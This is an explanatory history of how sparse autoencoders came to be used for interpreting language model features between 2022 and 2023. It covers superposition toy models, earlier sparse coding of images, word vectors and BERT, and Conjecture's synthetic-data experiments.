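# The origins of sparse autoencoders for language model features, 2022 to 2023

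## Superposition, dictionary learning and the sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network to split that activity into parts that a person can understand one at a time. It is a popular tool in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what neural networks do by reverse engineering their inner workings. Sparse autoencoders became prominent in the study of language models between late 2022 and autumn 2023, when three groups published on them: Conjecture, an AI safety company; an open group of volunteers and researchers; and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Later papers tend to cite the three together, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) does in its opening lines.

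Three groups within a year looks like multiple discovery, the same result reached by separate people at about the same time. Whether it was that is open to doubt, because the groups started from one paper, commented on each other's work and thanked each other in print. The main publications came in this order:

- September 2022: Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, show in miniature networks how a model can store more concepts than it has neurons.
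- December 2022: Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, written at Conjecture, recover known features from synthetic data.
- May 2023: Anthropic's interpretability team posts an informal update on unfinished work, superposition in attention layers included.
- June to July 2023: volunteers and independent researchers replicate the Conjecture result in public and share their code.
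- September 2023: Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, apply the method to trained language models.
- October 2023: Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, publish Anthropic's detailed study of a one-layer model.

In that last paper, Bricken and colleagues described the earlier reports as independent investigations and, in the same sentence, as a response to *Toy Models*. How accurate each description is depends partly on how much of the method the 2022 paper already contained.

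### Activations, neurons and features

The language models studied are transformers, networks that read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Each layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, for every token, called the layer's activation for that token. If the vector has 512 numbers, the activation is a point in a 512-dimensional space.

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention part moves information between tokens. The MLP layer works on one token at a time and consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Both parts add their output to the residual stream, a running vector that carries what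 the model has computed about a token through the stack.

A neuron that responds to a single kind of input is called monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated kinds is called polysemantic. Some neurons in vision networks are monosemantic, such as those that detect curves, but monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in language models. Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

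Directions in activation space may be the right unit of analysis if neurons are not. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". All the groups used "feature" to mean a direction in activation space meant to represent one property of the input. An activation is then a weighted sum of feature directions, and each weight measures how strongly its property is present.

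A property is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. Counting any function of the input as a property seemed too loose, since "cat plus car" would qualify. Counting only human-understandable concepts seemed too narrow, since a protein-folding model might find a chemical structure that no person yet understands. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model to check an answer against, so each later group had to find some way to work without one.

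An MLP layer has what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. Its nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which encourages features to align with neurons. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could apply any invertible linear transformation to it, undo the transformation in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with different coordinates. It therefore makes no sense to ask what a single coordinate of the residual stream means, and some method of finding directions is necessary from the start.

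### What the toy models showed

The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This would explain why neurons can be polysemantic even when the network has an incentive to make each one respond to a single feature. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, features interfere with each other, so when one is active, those with nearby directions seem slightly active as well. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they are rarely active together and the interference does little harm.

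Researchers had speculated about superposition before 2022. Elhage and colleagues set out to produce it in a network small enough to understand completely. They generated synthetic data in which each of n features is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this vector x into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

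h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a bias, a constant added to each output. The training loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance. A linear version, trained for comparison, is identical except that it lacks the ReLU.

The linear network kept the m most important features and dropped the rest at every level of sparsity. The ReLU network did the same on dense data. As the features grew sparser, it stored more than m of them by using directions that were not all at right angles. The least important features overlapped first, and eventually all of them did. With five features and two dimensions, the network trained on dense data stored two features at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each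 pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A bit of algebra explains the difference. For the linear network the loss comes down to two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The left-hand sum falls when the network represents a feature at full length. The right-hand sum is interference, and it punishes every pair of directions that are not perpendicular, so heavily that an extra feature never pays for itself. With a ReLU on the output, and only one feature active at a time, the interference between two features becomes ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². Directions that point away from each other have a negative product, the ReLU sets it to zero, and the overlap is free. A negative bias extends the same amnesty to small positive overlaps.

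The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension, h. The network can drop one feature, or it can store both as W = [1, −1], reading positive values of h as one feature and negative values as the other. This works until both are active together, when they cancel. Elhage and colleagues found that as sparsity and importance change, the best solution switches abruptly from dropping a feature to storing it in overlap with the other, which they called a phase change. They also trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute value of 100 features. Every neuron was monosemantic on dense data and highly polysemantic at the highest sparsity, so networks can compute on overlapping features as well as store them.

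The toy-model result itself is solid. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of it from an early draft with their own code, and Anthropic published their comments with the paper. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", though they thought the existence of superposition was more likely to carry over than the polygons. Their best argument was that the toy models match what people see in real networks, including polysemantic and monosemantic neurons in the same layer. That match is consistent with superposition, but also with other explanations of polysemantic neurons.

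### Three ways out

A late section of the paper, "The Strategic Picture of Superposition", discusses what to do about superposition, with safety as the motive. Elhage and colleagues argued that if researchers could list every feature in a model, they would have taken a significant step towards showing that it will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. They might show, for instance, that no deception feature takes part in particular computations. Elhage and colleagues did not expect such a feature to be missing altogether, since a model that represents the world will represent bad behaviour too. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues ended their own paper with the same ambition, which both papers called "enumerative safety".

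They saw three ways to get such a list.

One approach is to build models without superposition. This is easy in the toy networks, where adding an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute hidden activations, to the training loss removes superposition but leaves the model with a higher loss. A real model probably gains much more from superposition, because many features of language are extremely rare and giving each one its own neuron would take a far larger network. The paper uses its own authors as an example, since language models know about them even though their names must appear in fewer than one token in a million. Elhage and colleagues still saw some hope, because the real constraint is computation, and a network that did no computation for its inactive neurons might lose little by having more of them. Anthropic later abandoned this approach after finding that neurons could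 remain polysemantic even where superposition was impossible.

Another approach is to find an overcomplete basis after training, meaning a set of directions, more numerous than the dimensions, that describes how features are represented in the model's activations. This doesn't affect performance, because the model isn't changed. The paper identified four difficulties. Nobody knows in advance how many features to look for. The features found are no longer explicit parts of the network's structure, which makes it harder to connect the description to the network's mechanisms. Training no longer helps, since in the first approach interference pushes a network away from superposition, whereas here the analyst has to deal with however much superposition training has produced. The engineering is also daunting, because one might have to factor a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens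 into something a thousand or more times larger.

One could combine the two approaches by training a model with less superposition and then analysing what remains. Reducing superposition slightly should barely increase the loss, because training settles at the amount where a little more or a little less makes no difference to it.

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues thought all three approaches were feasible for someone who does not need a competitive model, but very difficult for a modern language model. They called the search for an overcomplete basis "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem" and gave the mathematics in a footnote, but did not choose an algorithm. The sparse autoencoder came later.

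### Dictionary learning and the sparse autoencoder

Sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, means finding a set of directions such that each data point is a weighted sum of only a few of them. The set is the dictionary. It is overcomplete when it has more directions than the data has dimensions. The idea is older than the study of superposition: neuroscientists used it in the 1990s to model vision, and others had tried it on word vectors and on transformers before 2022. For an activation x and directions d₁ to dₙ it looks for

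x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, with most of the f's equal to zero.

The footnote in *Toy Models* states the same problem as a matrix factorisation. H is a matrix of activations with one row per token, and the goal is to find matrices A and B whose product AB is close to H. The rows of B are the directions, and A contains the weights, which must be mostly zeros.

Both the directions and the weights are unknown, and the weights are hard to find even when the directions are known. An activation with 512 entries gives 512 equations, but a dictionary of 4,096 directions has 4,096 unknown weights, so infinitely many solutions fit. Only the requirement that the weights be sparse singles one out. Compressed sensing studies how to recover a sparse vector from too few measurements. In its exact form the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Classical dictionary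 learning methods go through the data points one at a time, either solving an easier version of the problem or searching greedily.

A sparse autoencoder replaces that search with a single fixed computation. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. This one has a single hidden layer, wider than the input. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, with the symbols changed, it is

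f = ReLU(E(x − a) + b)

x̂ = Df + a

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ), averaged over the data.

The encoder, on the top line, turns an activation x into feature activations f, one non-negative number per hidden unit. The decoder turns f back into x̂, an approximation of x, and the columns of D are the dictionary. E is a matrix of learned weights, and a and b are learned biases. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had used the same design without the bias a. The method has changed little since, and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) defines it with essentially these two equations.

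The loss trades off reconstruction accuracy against sparsity. Its first term is the squared reconstruction error, and its second is an L1 penalty on the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no gradient for training. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the L1 penalty. Too few hidden units activate if λ is too high, and too many if it is too low. Some units can also stop activating on every input. These dead neurons tend to stay inactive because no gradient passes through a ReLU that outputs zero.

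Both groups also fixed the length of each column of D at one. Otherwise training could halve every feature activation and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. It could repeat this until the penalty no longer encouraged sparsity.

The sparse autoencoder and the network in *Toy Models* are both autoencoders with a ReLU, but they expand and compress in opposite orders. The toy network compresses many features into few dimensions and then reconstructs them, imitating a model that has superposition. The sparse autoencoder expands the few dimensions of a real activation into many features, then reconstructs the activation from them. The L1 penalty in the proposal for models without superposition changes the language model itself. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers leave the model's weights unchanged and apply the penalty to a separate network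 trained on the model's recorded activations.

### An example by hand

Take three features in a plane, as unit vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The product of any two is −1/2, and the three add up to zero. Three features in two dimensions is superposition at its smallest.

Let d₂ be active with strength 2 and the others inactive, so that the activation is x = 2d₂ = (−1, √3). Given only x and the dictionary, we want to recover the weights (0, 2, 0). But since the three vectors sum to zero, adding the same amount c to all three weights changes nothing, and (c, 2 + c, c) reconstructs x perfectly for every c. At c = 1, for example, the weights (1, 3, 1) make all three features active. Reconstruction error is zero for all these solutions, but the L1 penalty for nonnegative weights is 2 + 3c, which is smallest at c = 0. A penalty on the squares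 of the weights, with negative weights allowed, would instead be smallest at c = −2/3, which spreads the answer over all three features as (−2/3, 4/3, −2/3).

The encoder has to find this answer without searching. If it uses the dictionary itself, f = ReLU(Dᵀx), each hidden unit takes the dot product of x with its own direction. The products are (−1, 2, −1), and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, giving (0, 2, 0), which is exactly the right answer.

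Now let d₁ and d₂ both be active with strength 1. The activation is d₁ + d₂ = (1/2, √3/2), the products are (0.5, 0.5, −1), and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). It has picked the right features at half their strength, because each one's overlap with the other drags it down. A search would do better. The weights that fit are (1 + c, 1 + c, c), and among those without negative entries the L1 penalty is smallest at (1, 1, 0), the true answer. (The ban on negative weights is doing real work in this case. The point d₁ + d₂ is also −d₃, so with negative weights allowed (0, 0, −1) would be cheaper, and wrong.)

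Training may find a better encoder than Dᵀ, but no encoder of this form can be exact on all such inputs. Suppose the hidden unit for d₂ has encoder vector e. To return the correct strength whenever d₂ is active alone, it needs e·d₂ = 1 and no bias. To output zero when d₁ or d₃ is active alone, it needs e·d₁ and e·d₃ to be zero or less. Since the three directions sum to zero, e·d₁ + e·d₃ must equal −1, so at least one of the two is negative, and the unit's output is too low whenever that feature is active together with d₂. Bricken and colleagues therefore treat the encoder as a faster but less accurate approximation to stronger sparse coding algorithms. Those algorithms can fail too. If all three features are active with strength 1, the activation is the zero vector, and no method can detect them.

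The L1 penalty has a cost of its own even when one feature is active alone and the encoder could get it right. Go back to x = 2d₂, set λ to 1, and ask which weight g on d₂ gives the lowest loss. The loss is

(2 − g)² + g

and its slope, −2(2 − g) + 1, is zero at g = 1.5. Reporting the true strength of 2 costs 2 in total, while reporting 1.5 costs 1.75, so training prefers the wrong number. In general a feature of strength s comes out as s − λ/2, and one weaker than λ/2 disappears. A smaller λ shrinks the features less and lets more of them switch on. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call this systematic underestimation shrinkage, and their remedy was to split the encoder's job in two, so that one part decides which features are active and another estimates how strongly.

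## Sparse coding of word vectors and transformers before 2022

The sparse autoencoder's loss function goes back to 1996, when two vision researchers used a loss of the same form to explain why cells in the brain respond to images as they do. Language researchers applied the idea to word vectors in the 2010s and to a transformer's activations in 2021.

### Natural images

The primary visual cortex contains simple cells, neurons that each respond best to an edge or bar in one small part of the visual field, at one orientation and one scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether a sparse description of natural scenes would be enough to produce such cells. They treated an image as a weighted sum of patterns, which they called basis functions and which play the part of a dictionary's directions. They then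 looked for the patterns and weights that minimize

E = Σ(image − reconstruction)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

where aᵢ is the weight on pattern i, σ is a scaling constant and S is a function that makes it expensive to spread activity over many weights. They tried three versions of S and got qualitatively similar results with all of them. One of the three was the absolute value |x|, which makes the second term an L1 penalty.

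For each image, the algorithm held the patterns fixed and searched for the best weights, rather than computing them with an encoder. It then adjusted the patterns slightly to lower the average loss over many images, and repeated the process. Olshausen and Field first ran it on artificial images built from known sparse components, some overlapping, and it recovered the components. The Conjecture team relied on the same kind of check in 2022.

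For real data, Olshausen and Field cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all of the 192 learned patterns were small, oriented edges at various scales. The patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells, which Olshausen and Field called reasonably similar. Principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, produces patterns that spread across the whole patch and mostly resemble no known cell.

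Olshausen and Field's dictionary had 192 patterns for 256 pixels, but they judged overcompleteness by the number of "meaningful dimensions in the input", which they had lowered by filtering out the finest detail. They pointed out that the algorithm allows an overcomplete set, because the sparseness cost forces a choice between overlapping patterns.

A year later, Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, suggested that an overcomplete code could explain why simple cells in the cortex deviate weakly from linearity. If patterns overlap, a sparse code uses only those it needs for a given image, so the weight on one pattern depends on which others are available. The weight is then no longer a purely linear function of the image.

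### Word vectors

The individual numbers in a word vector mean nothing to a human reader, whereas theories of word meaning tend to sort words into classes. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) tried to bring word vectors closer to these theories by converting existing vectors into longer ones that are mostly zeros, using no other information about the words. They cited Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper as a precedent. One of their methods was sparse coding with an L1 penalty, and the other also required that no weight be negative. *Arabic Named Entity Recognition using Word Representations* (2018) later applied both methods to Arabic.

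Faruqui and colleagues used a word intrusion test to measure whether the new dimensions were meaningful. A person sees several words that score highly on one dimension and one word that does not, and has to pick out the intruder. This is easy if the high-scoring words have something in common. People found the sparse vectors more interpretable than the originals.

In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016, journal version 2018), Sanjeev Arora and colleagues studied words with several meanings. Standard word vectors are assigned by spelling, so the noun "light" and the adjective "light" share one. Arora and colleagues argued that the shared vector is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses, and that sparse coding can recover those sense vectors. Of the word-vector papers, this one is closest to the later language of superposition,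 though the mixing has a different cause. The senses share a vector because the embedding method assigns one vector per word, and they would share it however many dimensions the vectors had.

In *SPINE* (2017), short for "sparse interpretable neural embeddings", Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on two widely used sets of word vectors, GloVe and word2vec. They used a denoising k-sparse autoencoder. "Denoising" means that the network must restore a clean vector from a corrupted one, and "k-sparse" means that only about k hidden units should be active for any input. The loss, which *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) sets out, combines squared reconstruction error with two sparsity terms in place of the L1 penalty. In a large crowdsourced intrusion test, their vectors were more interpretable than those of the existing methods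 they compared. The idea of training a wide, sparse autoencoder on a language system's vectors to make them readable was therefore in print five years before the Conjecture report. The biomedical paper traces sparse autoencoders back further, to lecture slides by the computer scientist Andrew Ng.

Olshausen turned to language in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which he co-wrote. The researchers applied non-negative sparse coding to vectors from several embedding methods and found directions with clear meanings, which they called word factors. They also used the factors to improve on the best existing results in word analogy tasks, such as "king minus man plus woman". In an example from a later paper by two of the same researchers, the vector for "apple" is a weighted sum in which a factor for mobile technology and IT has weight 0.22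 and one for fruit 0.16, with smaller amounts for organisms and desserts. The senses are recognizable, but the largest share, 0.42, belongs to "other".

### Yun and colleagues on BERT

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) is the closest precursor of the 2023 work. It applied dictionary learning to the activations of a transformer instead of to word vectors. Yun and Chen wrote it with Olshausen and Yann LeCun, who was then at Facebook AI Research and New York University. They posted the paper in March 2021 and presented it at a workshop that June, more than a year before *Toy Models of Superposition*.

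Yun and colleagues criticized probing, then the usual way of studying transformers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations to predict something they already have labels for, such as parts of speech. It can only test for structures researchers have already thought of, and Yun and colleagues wanted a method that could find others.

Yun and colleagues studied BERT base, a transformer with 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. BERT learned by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas the models in the later papers predict the next word. Yun and colleagues left BERT's weights unchanged and collected the output of its layers, which is the residual stream. Because every layer adds to that stream, they reasoned that a layer's output should be a sum of contributions from all the layers below it, so they learned a single dictionary for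 all layers. The blogger credwood, who adapted their code to GPT-type models, reports in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* that in practice Yun and colleagues used every other layer. That fits the paper's examples, which all come from even-numbered layers.

Each activation x is modelled as

x = Φα + ε, with no negative entries in α

The columns of Φ, which Yun and colleagues call transformer factors, form the dictionary. The vector α holds the factors' weights, and ε is a small error. To find α, Yun and colleagues minimized half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the weights, which is the sparse autoencoder's loss up to a constant.

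The difference lies in how they minimized it. They used FISTA, an algorithm that improves the weights in repeated rounds. Each round takes the part of x that the current weights leave unexplained, computes its dot product with every direction in the dictionary, and adds a multiple of the results to the weights. It then subtracts a small amount for the L1 penalty and sets any negative weight to zero. (FISTA also carries some momentum from round to round, which makes it faster.)

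The three-vector example from the previous section shows how repetition improves the weights. When x = d₁ + d₂, the true weights are (1, 1, 0). With a penalty small enough to ignore, no momentum, and the products added in full, the first round gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), the same half-strength answer that the encoder gave. The products of the unexplained half of x with the three directions are (0.25, 0.25, −0.5), so the second round gives (0.75, 0.75, 0). The third gives (0.875, 0.875, 0), and further rounds bring the weights closer to their true values. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is in effect one such round, with learned weights in place of the dictionary.

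Yun and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds for each batch of 200 activations, though 300 were usually enough. After each batch they updated the dictionary once, giving less weight to activations from frequent tokens, since words like "the" would otherwise dominate. They tried λ from 0.03 to 3 and chose 0.27. Training took 200,000 steps and about two days on one consumer graphics card, an Nvidia 1080 Ti.

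### What the factors were, and how they were checked

To sort the factors, Yun and colleagues scored each one's importance at every layer by averaging its 1,000 largest weights at that layer. Some factors' scores peaked in the early layers and then slowly declined, while others rose gradually and peaked late.

The early factors mostly pick out one sense of a word. Factor 30, for example, represents "left" as a form of the verb "leave". At layer 0 its top examples mix that sense with the left hand and the left wing of a party, but by layer 4 only the verb remains. The late factors respond to patterns across a phrase or sentence, such as several adjectives in a row, African names, or something bad happening to someone. One responds to measurements with a conversion in brackets, like "56 inches (140 cm)", which surprised the researchers. A few factors cover longer stretches of text, including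 one for repetitive passages and one for the openings of biographies. The importance score didn't distinguish these from the phrase-level factors, so Yun and colleagues sorted them by hand.

In one of several checks, Yun and colleagues took ten phrase-level factors and counted how many of the 200 strongest examples at a layer fitted each factor's description. The unit-conversion factor scored 0 percent at layers 4 and 6, 64.5 percent at layer 8 and 95.5 percent at layer 10. Most of the others scored above 95 percent at layer 10, though a factor for institutions with an abbreviation reached only 63 percent. The counts cover only the strongest activations, which are likely to fit a factor's description best. Even so, the top three examples for the factor for "light" as illumination include a light-brown Volkswagen. In the preprint, they wrote that all the top words in the table settled on a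 single sense, but they changed this to "nearly all" in the published version.

The Brown corpus, in which people had labelled every word with its part of speech, provided an outside standard for the verb "left". A simple classifier using only the activation of factor 30 at layer 4 distinguished the verb from other uses of the word with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5 percent. A version of BERT with further training on part-of-speech tagging scored 96.3 percent, and an older type of tagger scored 94.1 percent. This is good evidence that the factor tracks the verb, but it covers only one factor and one word, and the margin over BERT is tiny.

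They also rewrote sentences to see how a factor would respond. Factor 35 at layer 8 was supposed to detect consecutive adjectives, and its strongest example was a review of an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs".

| Text | Activation of factor 35 |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 9.5 |
| Different positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
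| New sentence, written to contain the pattern | 7.9 |
| First adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives ("natural, smooth, rock, electronic") | 6.2 |
| Most adjectives replaced by an unknown-word marker | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

Yun and colleagues took this as confirmation, because texts closer to the pattern produce higher activations. But the factor's activation is a third lower for neutral adjectives than for enthusiastic ones, although both are equally consecutive, and more than half of it remains when most of the adjectives are gone. The factor's top examples are nearly all reviews of music, films and television, so it may respond partly to the language of criticism.

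For factors that depend on longer text, they used LIME, a general method for explaining a model's output. LIME repeatedly masks random words, records the factor's activation each time, and fits a linear model to estimate how much each word contributes. For the biography factor, the words that contributed most were those giving the person's name, birth date, family relations and career.

### Was the dictionary overcomplete?

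Yun and colleagues wrote in this 2021 paper that "Typically m > d so that the representation is *overcomplete*", where m is the number of factors and d is the activation dimension. Bricken and colleagues instead describe its basis as undercomplete, which would mean it had fewer factors than the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, too few for superposition. The paper gives no value for m in its main text or its appendix on the optimization. The highest-numbered factor in the main text is 322, which is compatible with either description.

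The paper therefore doesn't support the label, and its one general statement suggests the opposite. Bricken and colleagues may have taken the size from the code, or they may have been thinking of how one dictionary served many layers, whose features together could far outnumber 768, but both explanations are guesses.

### From visualization to reverse engineering

Yun and colleagues called dictionary learning a visualization tool to supplement probing, and they wanted to see what linguistic patterns BERT had learned. The 2023 groups wanted to find the parts of a network so they could reverse engineer it, and eventually to list all of those parts. A few striking factors are not enough for that. It also matters what share of the dictionary is interpretable and how much of the model's behaviour the dictionary captures, neither of which Yun and colleagues measured.

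They also did not explain why there should be more factors than dimensions. The title of their paper includes the phrase "linear superposition", but there it means only a weighted sum. The superposition hypothesis gave a reason in 2022, which made an overcomplete dictionary a prediction about the network rather than a convenient choice. Outsiders could see the connection between the two lines of work. When Anthropic had published results only on toy models, credwood called the BERT paper the most promising work in the area.

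They also differ in scale. The earlier work's 200,000 steps, at 200 activations each, come to 40 million activations. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion, 200 times as many, and their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons. They found that more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret. At that scale, a one-pass encoder needs far less computation than a search that takes hundreds of rounds per batch.

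The largest gap in the evidence is that Yun and colleagues never tested whether the factors affect BERT's output. They changed the input text and recorded how the factors responded, but they did not change the factors themselves. One of Bricken and colleagues' criteria for a good decomposition was that such downstream effects agree with the interpretation drawn from the inputs. A direction can closely follow a pattern in the text without the model using that direction, and none of the checks on BERT could have detected this.

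## The Conjecture report of December 2022

On 13 December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, on the forum LessWrong. They first tested the sparse autoencoder on artificial activations whose features they had chosen, because no one can check a dictionary learned from a real language model against the model's true features. The autoencoder's decoder learned close copies of the directions that had generated the artificial data, but the results on a small language model were much harder to interpret.

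The success on artificial data slightly surprised the team, and other researchers they had talked to hadn't expected it either. A dictionary of wrong directions might also achieve a low training loss. Suppose two perpendicular features are both active with strength 1. Representing them separately gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single hidden unit pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of √2, about 1.41, so an autoencoder could lower its loss by learning the mixture. The team did cite some theoretical grounds for hope, including a textbook proof that minimizing the L1 norm can recover sparse combinations of features, and a 2022 paper by Whittington and colleagues about autoencoders with sparse, non-negative hidden units.

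### Building the artificial data

Each artificial activation is a weighted sum of known directions:

x = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + s₅₁₂g₅₁₂

The team drew the true features, g₁ to g₅₁₂, at random from the unit sphere in 256 dimensions. Because there are twice as many features as dimensions, their directions have to overlap, but only slightly. The dot product of two random unit vectors in 256 dimensions is typically about 1/16 in magnitude, compared with 1/2 for the three vectors in a plane in the earlier example.

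Most of the weights s are zero, and on average about five of the 512 features are active at once. The team wanted some features to be more common than others and some pairs to occur together, as they expected in real networks. Conjecture's recipe for one activation was as follows:

1. Draw one number per feature from a normal distribution with a fixed, random covariance matrix, so that the numbers for some pairs of features tend to rise and fall together.
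2. Replace each number by its position on the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution, which lies between 0 and 1. A draw of 1.0 becomes 0.84, and a draw of −1.0 becomes 0.16.
3. Multiply each result by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the feature's index. If the factor were 0.99 per step, for example, feature 101 would be about 0.37 times as likely to be active as feature 1.
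4. Rescale all the results so that about five features are active on average.
5. Treat each result as a probability and switch the feature on or off at random.
6. Give each active feature a strength drawn from a uniform distribution.

This was more elaborate than the basic setup in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where features were independent and equally frequent. It was also more elaborate than many later toy experiments. According to *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a much larger synthetic dataset, toy experiments with sparse autoencoders typically use fewer than ten features and often let them fire independently.

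Readers of the post still found the data too easy. They objected that two features per dimension is a very favourable ratio, and asked why the team had made these assumptions without first looking at how real MLP activations are distributed. Sharkey replied that the comments had made him less confident in the way the team generated the data. Elhage and colleagues had let a network arrange its own features in superposition, and he thought randomly chosen directions might be somewhat less natural.

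### The autoencoder and its score

The autoencoder was the one described earlier, without the bias a, and its loss had the same two terms. Here m is the number of hidden units, or dictionary size, and α is the L1 coefficient. The team initialized the decoder matrix D orthogonally, a standard way to spread the starting directions apart, and trained with the Adam optimizer. They set m to 512, the true number of features, except when testing dictionary size.

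Comparing D with the true features column by column would not work, because a perfect autoencoder may learn them in any order. The team therefore used the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. For G true features it is

MMCS = (1/G) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, dⱼ)

where dⱼ is column j of D. For every true feature, one finds the learned direction that is closest to it in angle and notes the cosine, and then one averages the cosines. A score of 1 means that the dictionary contains every true feature exactly. If an autoencoder learned two of the three directions in the plane perfectly and missed the last by 30 degrees, the cosines would be 1, 1 and 0.87, and the MMCS would be 0.96.

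MMCS depends only on the learned directions that best match each true feature, so adding directions to a dictionary can't lower its score. A dictionary could contain all 512 true features along with thousands of meaningless directions and still score 1. Conjecture's team listed a related weakness, that MMCS does not detect multiple copies of the same feature. A large dictionary would not score well by chance, however, since by a rough calculation 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions would score only a little over 0.2.

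### What the autoencoder recovered

With the dictionary at the right size, the autoencoder recovered the true features for L1 coefficients from about 0.03 to about 0.3, a range the team called the "Goldilocks zone". Below this range, the autoencoder can reach a low reconstruction error while learning the wrong directions.

The tenfold range is useful only if one knows where it lies, and later work suggests that missing it matters a great deal. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the number of features that an autoencoder activates per token, which in the Conjecture design depends on the L1 coefficient. They found that an autoencoder with the wrong number fails to separate the underlying features, and that one with too small a number mixes correlated features together. This is the √2 saving from the example above, which favors mixtures when the penalty is too strong.

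The results were less sensitive to dictionary size. With α at 0.1, dictionaries between one and eight times the true number of features recovered those features almost completely, and the score fell only slowly as the dictionaries grew. Nobody knows how many features a real model contains, so being able to use a generously large dictionary was useful. The score stayed high partly because the MMCS doesn't count surplus directions, but a high score still required the dictionary to contain the true features.

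Larger dictionaries also needed larger L1 coefficients, so the team had to search over both settings at once. This was probably at least partly an artefact of the team dividing the penalty by the number of hidden units, which Sharkey later regretted.

Recovery also depends on how sparse the data is. In Conjecture's data, a typical feature is active about 1 percent of the time. If features were independent, two features of average frequency would occur together in about one activation in 10,000, so there would be little benefit to learning a mixture of them. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a later LessWrong post, each feature was active on about half of the inputs, and the toy network stored the features in a two-dimensional space. The autoencoders learned combinations of features instead of the individual features at every learning rate and sparsity coefficient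 tested. Most of the effect persisted when the autoencoder received isolated features 75 percent of the time. The Conjecture result was therefore shown only for very sparse data, and whether real activations are sparse enough is an empirical question.

### Choosing settings without the answers

The true features of a language model aren't known, so the MMCS can't be computed for one. The team looked for measures that didn't require the true features but would point to the same settings as the MMCS did when those features were known. They developed several, assuming that if one failed on real data, the others might still work.

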